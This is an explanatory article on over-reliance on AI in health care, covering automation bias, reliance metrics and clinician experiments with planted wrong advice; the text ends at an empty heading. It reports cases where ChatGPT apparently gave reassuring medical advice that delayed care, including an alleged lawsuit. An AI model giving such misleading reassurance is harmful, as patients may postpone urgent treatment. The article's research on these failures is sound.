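# Over-reliance on AI in health and care: effects on thoroughness, personal responsibility and care for others

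## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means following or trusting an AI output when one's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have been better. Researchers studied the same habit in pilots and plant operators long before hospitals bought AI software. In health care, the subject covers clinicians who use AI to read scans or draft notes, and members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. It also includes the wider concern that people who can hand a task to a machine will feel less responsible for the result and do less for one another.

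In *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare*, Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues (2026) describe a possible case of over-reliance in emergency medicine. An elderly patient fell and had a painful left shoulder. An AI program marked a fracture of the upper arm bone on the X-ray. The radiologist examined the images, confirmed the fracture and did not mention a dislocation. An emergency doctor with little experience of reading X-rays trusted the report, and an orthopaedic surgeon, who had only heard the finding, advised a follow-up after two weeks. New X-rays then showed that the shoulder was dislocated, as did a second look at the first set. The patient was left with a torn rotator cuff and a badly restricted arm. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues ask whether radiologists read X-rays less carefully once a program has pointed something out. One case can't settle that,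 because radiologists also missed dislocations before AI, and here two other doctors acted on the radiologist's reading.

Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case involving a patient in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*. A 63-year-old man had bouts of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. After the second bout, he asked ChatGPT whether the procedure could cause visual disturbance. ChatGPT replied that this was possible and usually temporary, and advised him to tell his doctor. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later, he had a third bout and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He recovered fully. The paper's title overstates ChatGPT's role, since the specialist who performed the procedure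 had also called the symptoms harmless. Still, the man could have had ChatGPT's answer checked. The specialist had told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if the symptoms came back, and he already suspected a stroke. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, it advised seeking immediate medical attention.

That man used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes a more recent allegation, made in a lawsuit, that ChatGPT urged a man to stay "recliner-bound" in the period before he had a massive pulmonary embolism in July 2025. OpenAI replied, according to Quartz (2026), that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that newer versions better recognise when a user needs a professional.

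### The tools in use

Clinicians now use several kinds of AI. Image-reading software marks suspected fractures, tumours or bleeding on scans. Risk alerts in the electronic record warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other software drafts consultation notes or replies to patients' messages for a clinician to correct and sign. Many of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in reply to text. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis and only 11 concerned paperwork, so there is more evidence about image reading than about drafted notes.

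Members of the public mostly use chatbots. OpenAI says over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, a figure that the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats. In July 2026 the company announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*.

Strong and colleagues counted 121 of their 140 studies as favourable to AI help on the outcome each study had chosen. They warn against treating this count as an estimate of benefit, because many studies took place in controlled settings and few followed what happened to patients.

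### Over-reliance and its neighbours

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting or ignoring an AI output that is correct and would have helped. A doctor over-relies by starting treatment on a false sepsis alert without opening the patient's chart, and under-relies by dismissing a true alert because yesterday's were false.

Reliance differs from trust because it is something people do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general and turn down a particular recommendation. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show whether anyone over-relied.

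Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. A radiologist shows this bias by dismissing a suspicious shadow because the software rated the scan benign. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a task because a person thinks a machine is handling it. Nurses who look at a heart monitor less often because they rely on its alarm show complacency, even if nothing goes wrong. Researchers had usually treated the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single explanation of both based on attention.

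Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both by asking 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. In some scenarios the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug, while in others it missed that drug and flagged a safe one. Leaving out the safe drug because of the false alert counted as a commission error, and prescribing the dangerous one counted as an omission error. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they had a drug reference one click away.

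Without alerting software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. They missed it in 8% when the software correctly flagged it and in 78% when the software failed to flag it. They would have made many of the errors in that last group anyway, so only the extra 29 percentage points count as an effect of the faulty software. The same caution applies to the shoulder case, because nobody knows what the radiologist would have seen alone.

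Omission errors are easy to overlook because the clinician has no advice to weigh. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, proposes the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low risk score as evidence that the patient is safe.

Deskilling, which happens over a longer period, is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates single failures of judgement from a lasting pattern of letting a system do one's thinking, and notes that either can arise without the other. A doctor may accept one bad suggestion without losing any skill, while another who follows good suggestions for years may never make an error with the software running but struggle when it fails. Ibrahim and colleagues accept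 that losing speed at mental arithmetic because of calculators matters little, since calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. They see more danger in LLMs, which still make mistakes and which people use for reasoning and judgement in general.

### Why accuracy does not measure thoroughness

Thoroughness is how completely a person searches, reads and verifies before deciding. It differs from accuracy, which is whether the decision turns out right. If 5 of every 1,000 screening scans show a cancer, someone who calls every scan normal without opening it will be right 99.5% of the time. A careful reader can still be wrong, because some tumours are too faint for anyone to see.

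Checking may not help even when the correct answer is available. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the machine's wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". Any measure that counts only what people opened or looked at will score them as thorough.

Research on clinical AI mostly measures results. Strong and colleagues found 73 diagnostic studies with a quantifiable main outcome, which was accuracy in 39 of them. The others used sensitivity (the share of sick patients that readers identify), a related statistical score, agreement between readers, or time. None of these measures shows how completely a clinician searched. A shorter reading time, for instance, could mean that the reader skipped half the image or that the software spared them an unnecessary search. Ibrahim and colleagues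 recommend tracking what users do to verify an answer, such as whether they click through to the sources, because people who rely heavily on AI and rarely check it may be over-relying even when the usual scores look fine.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because confirming a very reliable result takes a clinician's limited time away from other patients. It becomes over-reliance when the skipped check was feasible and worth making.

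### Two ratios: RAIR and RSR

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people's final answers match the AI's. But this doesn't separate doctors who copied the AI's answer from those who would have given the same answer alone. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a procedure from research on human advice. Participants answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. The researchers exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell which of the two the participant relied on. They then calculate two ratios from the cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

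Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

In an invented example, a doctor judges 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 70 without the AI. The AI is right in 24 of the other 30, and the doctor switches to its answer in 16 of those, so RAIR is 16/24, or 67%. The AI is wrong in 10 of the 70 cases the doctor first got right, and the doctor keeps the correct answer in 6 of those, so RSR is 6/10, or 60%. The doctor switches from right to wrong in the other 4, and so finishes with 70 + 16 − 4 = 82 correct answers.

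The tool helps on average, raising accuracy from 70 to 82. This net gain of 12 comes from 16 patients who are diagnosed correctly only with the tool, minus 4 whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone but who are now misdiagnosed. Reporting only accuracy would hide these 4 new errors. If those patients have the dangerous conditions, total harm could rise even though accuracy improved.

Other doctors could work with the same AI on the same 100 cases and get very different ratios:

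| Doctor | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Patients worse off than without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor in the example | 16/24 (67%) | 6/10 (60%) | 82 | 4 |
| A doctor who switches less and never drops a right answer | 12/24 (50%) | 10/10 (100%) | 82 | 0 |
| A doctor who always follows the AI | 24/24 (100%) | 0/10 (0%) | 84 | 10 |

The top two rows have the same accuracy, but only one includes any harm. The bottom row is more awkward for critics of AI, because the doctor who never questions the machine gets the most cases right. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if a system's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever is right more often. Judging case by case helps only when people can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who could always tell them apart would reach 94 here.

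*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this point against the usual definitions. It separates how often people follow the advice from how well they judge when to follow it, and compares both with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task. This matters in practice because someone who follows advice too often may need only a warning, while someone who can't tell good advice from bad needs better information. Warning the second person may just turn over-reliance into under-reliance.

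Researchers have not agreed on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the metrics, found 13 studies that measured over-reliance as agreement with wrong advice, 10 that used RAIR and 9 that used RSR. The choice of measure affects how much over-reliance a study finds. In the invented example, the AI is wrong in 16 cases and the doctor ends up wrong in 10 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 63% by the first measure. But in 6 of those 10, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing any advice.

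RAIR and RSR exclude every case where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, including those where it confirms a mistake and perhaps makes the person surer of it. They also require a first answer, which people seldom record outside experiments. The radiologist in the shoulder case, for example, left no earlier reading to compare. Reliance on chatbots is even harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a reply can be partly right and a user can accept only some of it. The man with double vision accepted the chatbot's reassurance but not its advice to tell his doctor.

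Clinicians also sometimes accept AI advice only in part. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool in African primary care whose responses matched local guidelines 99% of the time, but evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, about 8% of the total. They judged that clinicians had adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, and had not acted on it in the other 48. A single ratio cannot adequately represent the 42 cases of partial adoption.

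### Three claims to test

The debate about over-reliance in health and care conflates three claims. The first is that AI help makes people less thorough, so that they search, read and verify less than they would alone. The second is that it makes them less responsible. This is partly a claim about felt responsibility, a person's own sense that they must answer for an outcome. Felt responsibility is distinct from legal liability and may weaken when other people or machines could also act (diffusion of responsibility). The third is that AI makes people less caring towards others, for instance through empathy offloading, which means leaving an AI system to comfort or understand someone.

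The claims that over-reliance on AI reduces thoroughness, personal responsibility and care for others each need their own evidence. A doctor can check less and still feel responsible for a mistake, and a person can send a grieving friend to a chatbot after thinking hard about what would help. RAIR and RSR are relevant only to the claim about thoroughness, and even there they measure people's decisions rather than how much they checked before deciding. Ibrahim and colleagues want over-reliance treated as a central research problem, but they concede that documented harms from LLMs are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of good measures. That is a fair reason to develop better measures, but all three claims remain unproven.

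## Why people check less when a machine helps

Most explanations for reduced checking come from older research on pilots and plant operators. People are busy with other tasks, they use the machine's answer as a shortcut, checking is tiring, and errors are too rare to keep them alert. With LLMs, well-written text may also discourage doubt. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note without reading it could have any of these reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

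### Attention, shortcuts and mental effort

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey say complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the ones they must do by hand compete for attention with the one the machine is doing. A nurse who prepares drugs while a monitor tracks a patient's heart will look at the drugs rather than the monitor, because nobody else will prepare them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), who apply this theory to clinics, expect time pressure and heavy workloads to make complacency worse. They also argue that experts are as prone to it as amateurs, because it is partly "learned carelessness". Someone who skips a check and sees no harm come of it has a reason to skip the next one, and an expert has had more chances to learn this habit.

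The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier explain automation bias as a shortcut in which people use the machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. A doctor who sees a low sepsis score may stop looking even with plenty of time, so a lighter workload might not help.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported that the aided students had a far lower response rate than those who relied only on their flight instruments. No lives were at risk in the simulator, so the gap may not be the same size in hospitals. But the unaided group managed the task, which suggests that the aid itself changed how the other students worked.

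Mental effort could lead people to check more or to check less. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, point out that people can hold only so much in mind at once, and that AI can free some of this capacity by organising scan findings or summarising research. A surgeon could use the freed capacity to check the AI's answer. But checking also takes effort, and Janhonen and colleagues warn that clinicians may find it pointless rubber-stamping that leaves them as tired as before.

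Vaishya and Vaish suggest that LLMs make doctors more likely to accept advice uncritically. They argue that a doctor who reads a fluent, coherent recommendation makes less effort to think of an alternative, and that a persuasive account can hide how uncertain the recommendation is. This is plausible, because a risk score of 0.8 leaves the doctor to work out what is wrong with the patient, whereas a written recommendation can supply a diagnosis and the reasons for it. But their article is an editorial and contains no measurements of the effect. Written reasons might even help, because a doctor can spot a false step in an explanation but not in a bare number.

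### The job of watching a reliable machine

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with work they do badly. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can, and the operator keeps the rest, including watching the machine in case it fails. But even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to a failure, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a doctor may tick a box to confirm having reviewed a drafted note without taking in its contents.

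A worse problem, according to Bainbridge, is that engineers install the machine because it makes better decisions than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether its decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task".

Operators' physical skills also deteriorate without use, and they struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Vaishya and Vaish have the same worry about trainee surgeons, who, unlike experienced surgeons, may have few past cases to compare with an AI recommendation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

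Medicine fits Bainbridge's account only in part. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare events on a quiet display. A nurse at a bank of heart monitors does something similar, but a radiologist has to make a decision about every scan. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they did too much checking. They still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

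People can also overestimate how reliable a machine is when its errors are rare. Suppose that errors fall at random and that a thorough check always finds them. If an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, a doctor who thoroughly checks 50 of its answers has only a 0.5% chance of finding them all correct. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, the chance is 36%. It would be understandable if a doctor who found no mistakes in the first 50 cases checked the next 50 less thoroughly.

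### When a check is worth making

A simple model illustrates how these influences combine. Let c be the cost of checking an AI answer, in minutes. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong and d the chance that a check catches the error. L is the harm that an uncaught error would do, expressed as the number of minutes it would be worth spending to prevent it. Finally, s is the share of that harm for which the checker feels answerable. From the checker's point of view, checking pays when

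s × p × d × L > c

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a GP checks AI-drafted replies to patients. Each check takes two minutes (c = 2) and catches half of all errors (d = 0.5), and the GP feels fully answerable for the result (s = 1). If 10% of drafts are wrong, the GP catches one error in every 20 checks, or 40 minutes of work. Checking is then worth the time only if the harm from an error would outweigh those 40 minutes. If 2% of drafts are wrong, catching one error takes 100 checks, and the threshold rises to 200 minutes. At either error rate, checking is well worth the time if the error could be a dangerous dose of a blood thinner, but not if it could only be a clumsy sentence.

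The threshold also rises if the GP feels less answerable or becomes worse at spotting errors:

| The GP | Harm at which checking pays, if 10% of drafts are wrong | Harm at which checking pays, if 2% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feels fully answerable and catches half of errors | 40 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Feels answerable for half the harm | 80 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Catches only a quarter of errors | 80 minutes | 400 minutes |
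| Feels half answerable and catches only a quarter | 160 minutes | 800 minutes |

Competing tasks raise c, because two minutes are harder to spare on a busy day. Fluent text may lower the GP's estimate of p without changing p itself. Whether AI lowers s in real clinicians is a question for research on felt responsibility.

Better AI makes each check less worthwhile. A GP who then checks less also loses practice and becomes worse at catching errors, which makes checking even less worthwhile. So a GP who stopped checking for good reasons, not out of laziness, may later be right not to start again because the skill has gone. Bainbridge had the same worry about the operators' successors.

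Patients may gain or lose when a GP stops checking because the AI has improved. If 10% of 1,000 drafts contain an error and a GP who checks them all catches half, 50 errors get through. If the error rate falls to 2% and the GP stops checking, only 20 get through. But if it falls only to 6% and the GP stops checking, 60 get through. A GP willing to spend up to 50 minutes to catch one error would stop checking at 6%, because checking would then take 67 minutes per error caught, up from 40. Stopping would also save the GP 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, so whether patients are worse off overall depends partly on how the GP uses that time.

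### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar result with a formal model of hiring, then tests it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter can either follow the AI's rating of a candidate or make the effort to find out the truth, which Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity always succeeds. The clearer the rating, the less reason the recruiter has to make the effort. Mistakes happen when the AI is good enough to follow but still sometimes wrong, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A perfect AI does no damage, and neither does a useless one, because the recruiter does the work instead.

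For the experiment, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and had 12 practice applications with feedback. These are his estimates for the 32 applications that followed, leaving out the group with perfect AI:

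| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| How often recruiters followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct yes-or-no decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker AI, which Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel". But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, while the group with the weaker AI slowed down. All the groups made about the same number of clicks to open parts of an application. The experiment shows that people take longer when they know their AI is often wrong, perhaps because they have to weigh doubtful advice as well as the application. It doesn't show that a good AI makes people less thorough than they would be alone.

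The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in yes-or-no decisions could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find this difference, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He notes that the two groups' instructions differed only slightly. One group read that their AI had performed "very well" and was right in about 85% of cases, and the other that theirs had performed "well" and was right in about 75%.

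Recruiters with the good AI got slightly more decisions right than those with no AI, though that difference could be chance too. Collins also quotes a retelling in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, with the mistaken claim that they made worse decisions.

His main objection is that the recruiters relied too little on the better AI. It was right 85% of the time by itself, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Recruiters working alone were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which also undermines the assumption in Dell'Acqua's model that effort always leads to the truth.

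The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, has since presented the experiment as foundational for an era of AI agents that carry out multi-step work by themselves. Such work is very different from giving yes-or-no advice on job applications, as the AI in the experiment did. Clinical work also differs, because a doctor's mistake can injure someone, whereas the recruiters could earn a bonus of at most $20 for accuracy. Doctors therefore have more reason to check and may not behave as the recruiters did.

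### Delegation and neglect

Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. A large medical trial tested a partial version of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read with AI support or by standard double reading. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment of harmless tumours, but it is strong evidence that people can do much less reading without missing more cancers.

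Saving time helps only if people use that time well. Janhonen and colleagues hope that clinicians will spend it on conversation and other parts of care that need a person, but they have no data showing that this happens. The GP's 33 hours could allow longer appointments, more appointments or a smaller staff.

*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that good reliance means the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. This makes sense for a difficult diagnosis, but doing the whole job every time would rule out most of the time savings that make AI attractive. For routine work, it's more useful to ask whether someone chose to check less, and what they knew when they made that choice.

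Above all, doctors need to know how often the AI is wrong for their own patients. The same review mentions a sepsis model, already in use, that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Doctors who assumed the model was accurate because it was in clinical use would have relied on it far too much.

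To decide when to check, a GP also needs to know how the error rate varies between patients, because AI systems fail unevenly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning it can do well on hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Suppose the GP's software is wrong in 1% of drafts for most patients but in 21% for one patient in 20, perhaps those with rare conditions. The average is still 2%. A GP who goes by the average will check when an error would take up more than 200 minutes. The right threshold is 400 minutes for most patients and 19 minutes for the unusual ones, so the GP checks too often for the majority and too rarely for the people most at risk.

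Some checks are worth making however good the AI is, because the clinician can easily find out something the software lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a program that clears a patient with severe walking difficulties to go home, with no record that the patient lives up several flights of stairs. The clinician could catch the mistake with one question. Checking can also be worthwhile when errors are rare but dangerous. The man with double vision could have called a doctor about ChatGPT's reassurance. If the call took ten minutes and had an even chance of catching a mistake, it would have been worth making even if ChatGPT were wrong only once in 1,000 times, provided that avoiding a stroke was worth two weeks of his time.

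Other checks are close to useless. Janhonen and colleagues point out that some systems are so complex that no clinician could assess a recommendation in the time available. They call this "decision substitution", because the clinician's approval is a formality. In the model, d is then close to zero, so checking is almost never worthwhile. A hospital that uses such a system would do better to test it regularly than to ask doctors to approve each result.

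Sensible delegation and neglect can look the same from outside. Two GPs might each read one in five of the drafts their software writes. One reads every draft that mentions a drug dose or an unusual condition, and knows how often the software has been wrong about each. The other reads whichever drafts arrive on a quiet morning, and wouldn't notice if an update made the software worse. Counting skipped checks would give both GPs the same score, so a researcher would also have to find out whether each one checks more when an error is more likely or more dangerous.

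## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

To find out whether clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes, researchers usually introduce some on purpose. They collect cases to which they know the answer, attach advice to each and make some of the advice wrong. Often they don't tell the clinicians that some of it is wrong. They then compare how many cases the clinicians get right when the advice is correct and when it is wrong.

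Comparing clinicians' performance with good advice to their performance with bad advice can mislead, because the difference includes the help from good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. To isolate the harm, experimenters need a third condition with no advice. Lyell's prescribing experiment had one, but several of the best-known experiments with clinicians did not.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Wrong advice often lowered performance. But in some studies clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, or felt less confident after following wrong ones, so they were not accepting advice blindly.

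### False ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each one looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product, though there was no AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

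| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Accuracy was far lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The experiment didn't compare either with unaided reading, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

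The table also shows some under-reliance. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists still chose a different grade about one time in five. They would have graded about 25 of the 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 28 if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced group would have graded 28 or 29 correctly, about the same as the fake AI.

A radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category without missing a cancer. For example, a normal breast and one with a harmless finding belong in different categories, but both women wait for their next screening. The inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would lead to needless follow-up tests more than to missed tumours.

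Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often in a smaller experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI system, but the researchers had shifted 30% of its grades by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw the AI's grade before deciding. When they saw it only after a first reading, they changed their grade to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

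These two rates measure slightly different things, since someone who sees the advice first might have made the same mistake without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends forming a view before seeing the advice, but the rates give little support to the idea that this protects a reader. The experiment had only six readers, so it can't rule the idea out either.

### Explanations that come with the advice

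In 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested whether showing clinicians why an AI system reached its answer helps them notice when the reason is bad. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

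Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions.

| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
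| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

This is stronger evidence of harm than the mammogram experiments provide, because the participants also judged cases without help, which shows that the biased model made them worse. Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to a gain of about seven points. Explanations may help a little, but they clearly did not make up the full loss.

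Many participants may not have known what to look for. Two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Pesapane's experiment seems to contradict this result. Radiologists followed wrong advice 36% of the time without heatmaps showing which parts of the mammogram had influenced the AI, and 18% of the time with them. But they always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, when reading the same 200 mammograms for the third time. The way the researchers planted the errors may also have made them easier to spot. If they altered the AI's grade but left the heatmap unchanged, the two might not match, and a careful reader would notice. When an AI's grade is really wrong, its heatmap would tend to fit the wrong grade.

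Other research on explanations is also divided. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty mattered. Of these, 38 reported that they made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy. But 22, evidently including some of the same studies, found that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

### Physicians who had trained in the use of AI

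*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources.

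Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of about 18 points.

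These averages probably understate the effect of each error, because only half of the second group's recommendations contained one. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they scored about 62% on the altered ones. They had 12 minutes per case, could check other sources and didn't have to look at the AI's answer, so a lack of time or choice doesn't easily explain the result.

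The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added safeguard on 72 physicians who had received AI training.

### Is it automation bias or just bad information?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu disputed Qazi and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that wrong information of any kind harms reasoning. A physician who reads a mistaken consultation letter may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, the trial shows that errors mislead doctors but does not establish that doctors defer to machines.

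The objection is fair, because the trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice. To settle the dispute, researchers would need another group of physicians who receive the same wrong advice but believe a human colleague wrote it. Comparing the two groups' scores would show whether the AI label made the errors lower scores more. A group with no advice would show how much the errors lowered scores in both groups.

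Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared AI and human sources of advice using X-rays. Each of the 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine received eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis for each. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

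Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when they received inaccurate advice than when they received accurate advice, and the AI label made no significant difference. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label but followed it about as often, which suggests that disliking AI offers little protection against wrong advice.

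*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found a similar result with a different task. Physicians decided how much of an effective drug to give to patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. Most gave more doses to patients whom the AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive, and afterwards judged that the drug worked better in those patients. This happened regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. This error is more troubling than a single wrong diagnosis because the doctors could apply their false belief about the drug to later patients.

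Even if doctors accept wrong advice from colleagues as readily as from AI, AI could increase the number of errors they accept. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software can attach a suggestion to every case before the doctor has looked at it. It may also repeat the same mistake across many hospitals.

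Individuals differed widely. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis on both X-rays with inaccurate advice, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the people who got both wrong "susceptible", but some of them may just have found the X-rays hard. A doctor who would misread such an X-ray half the time when working alone has a one in four chance of getting both wrong even if the advice has no effect on them.

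### How many errors would doctors make anyway?

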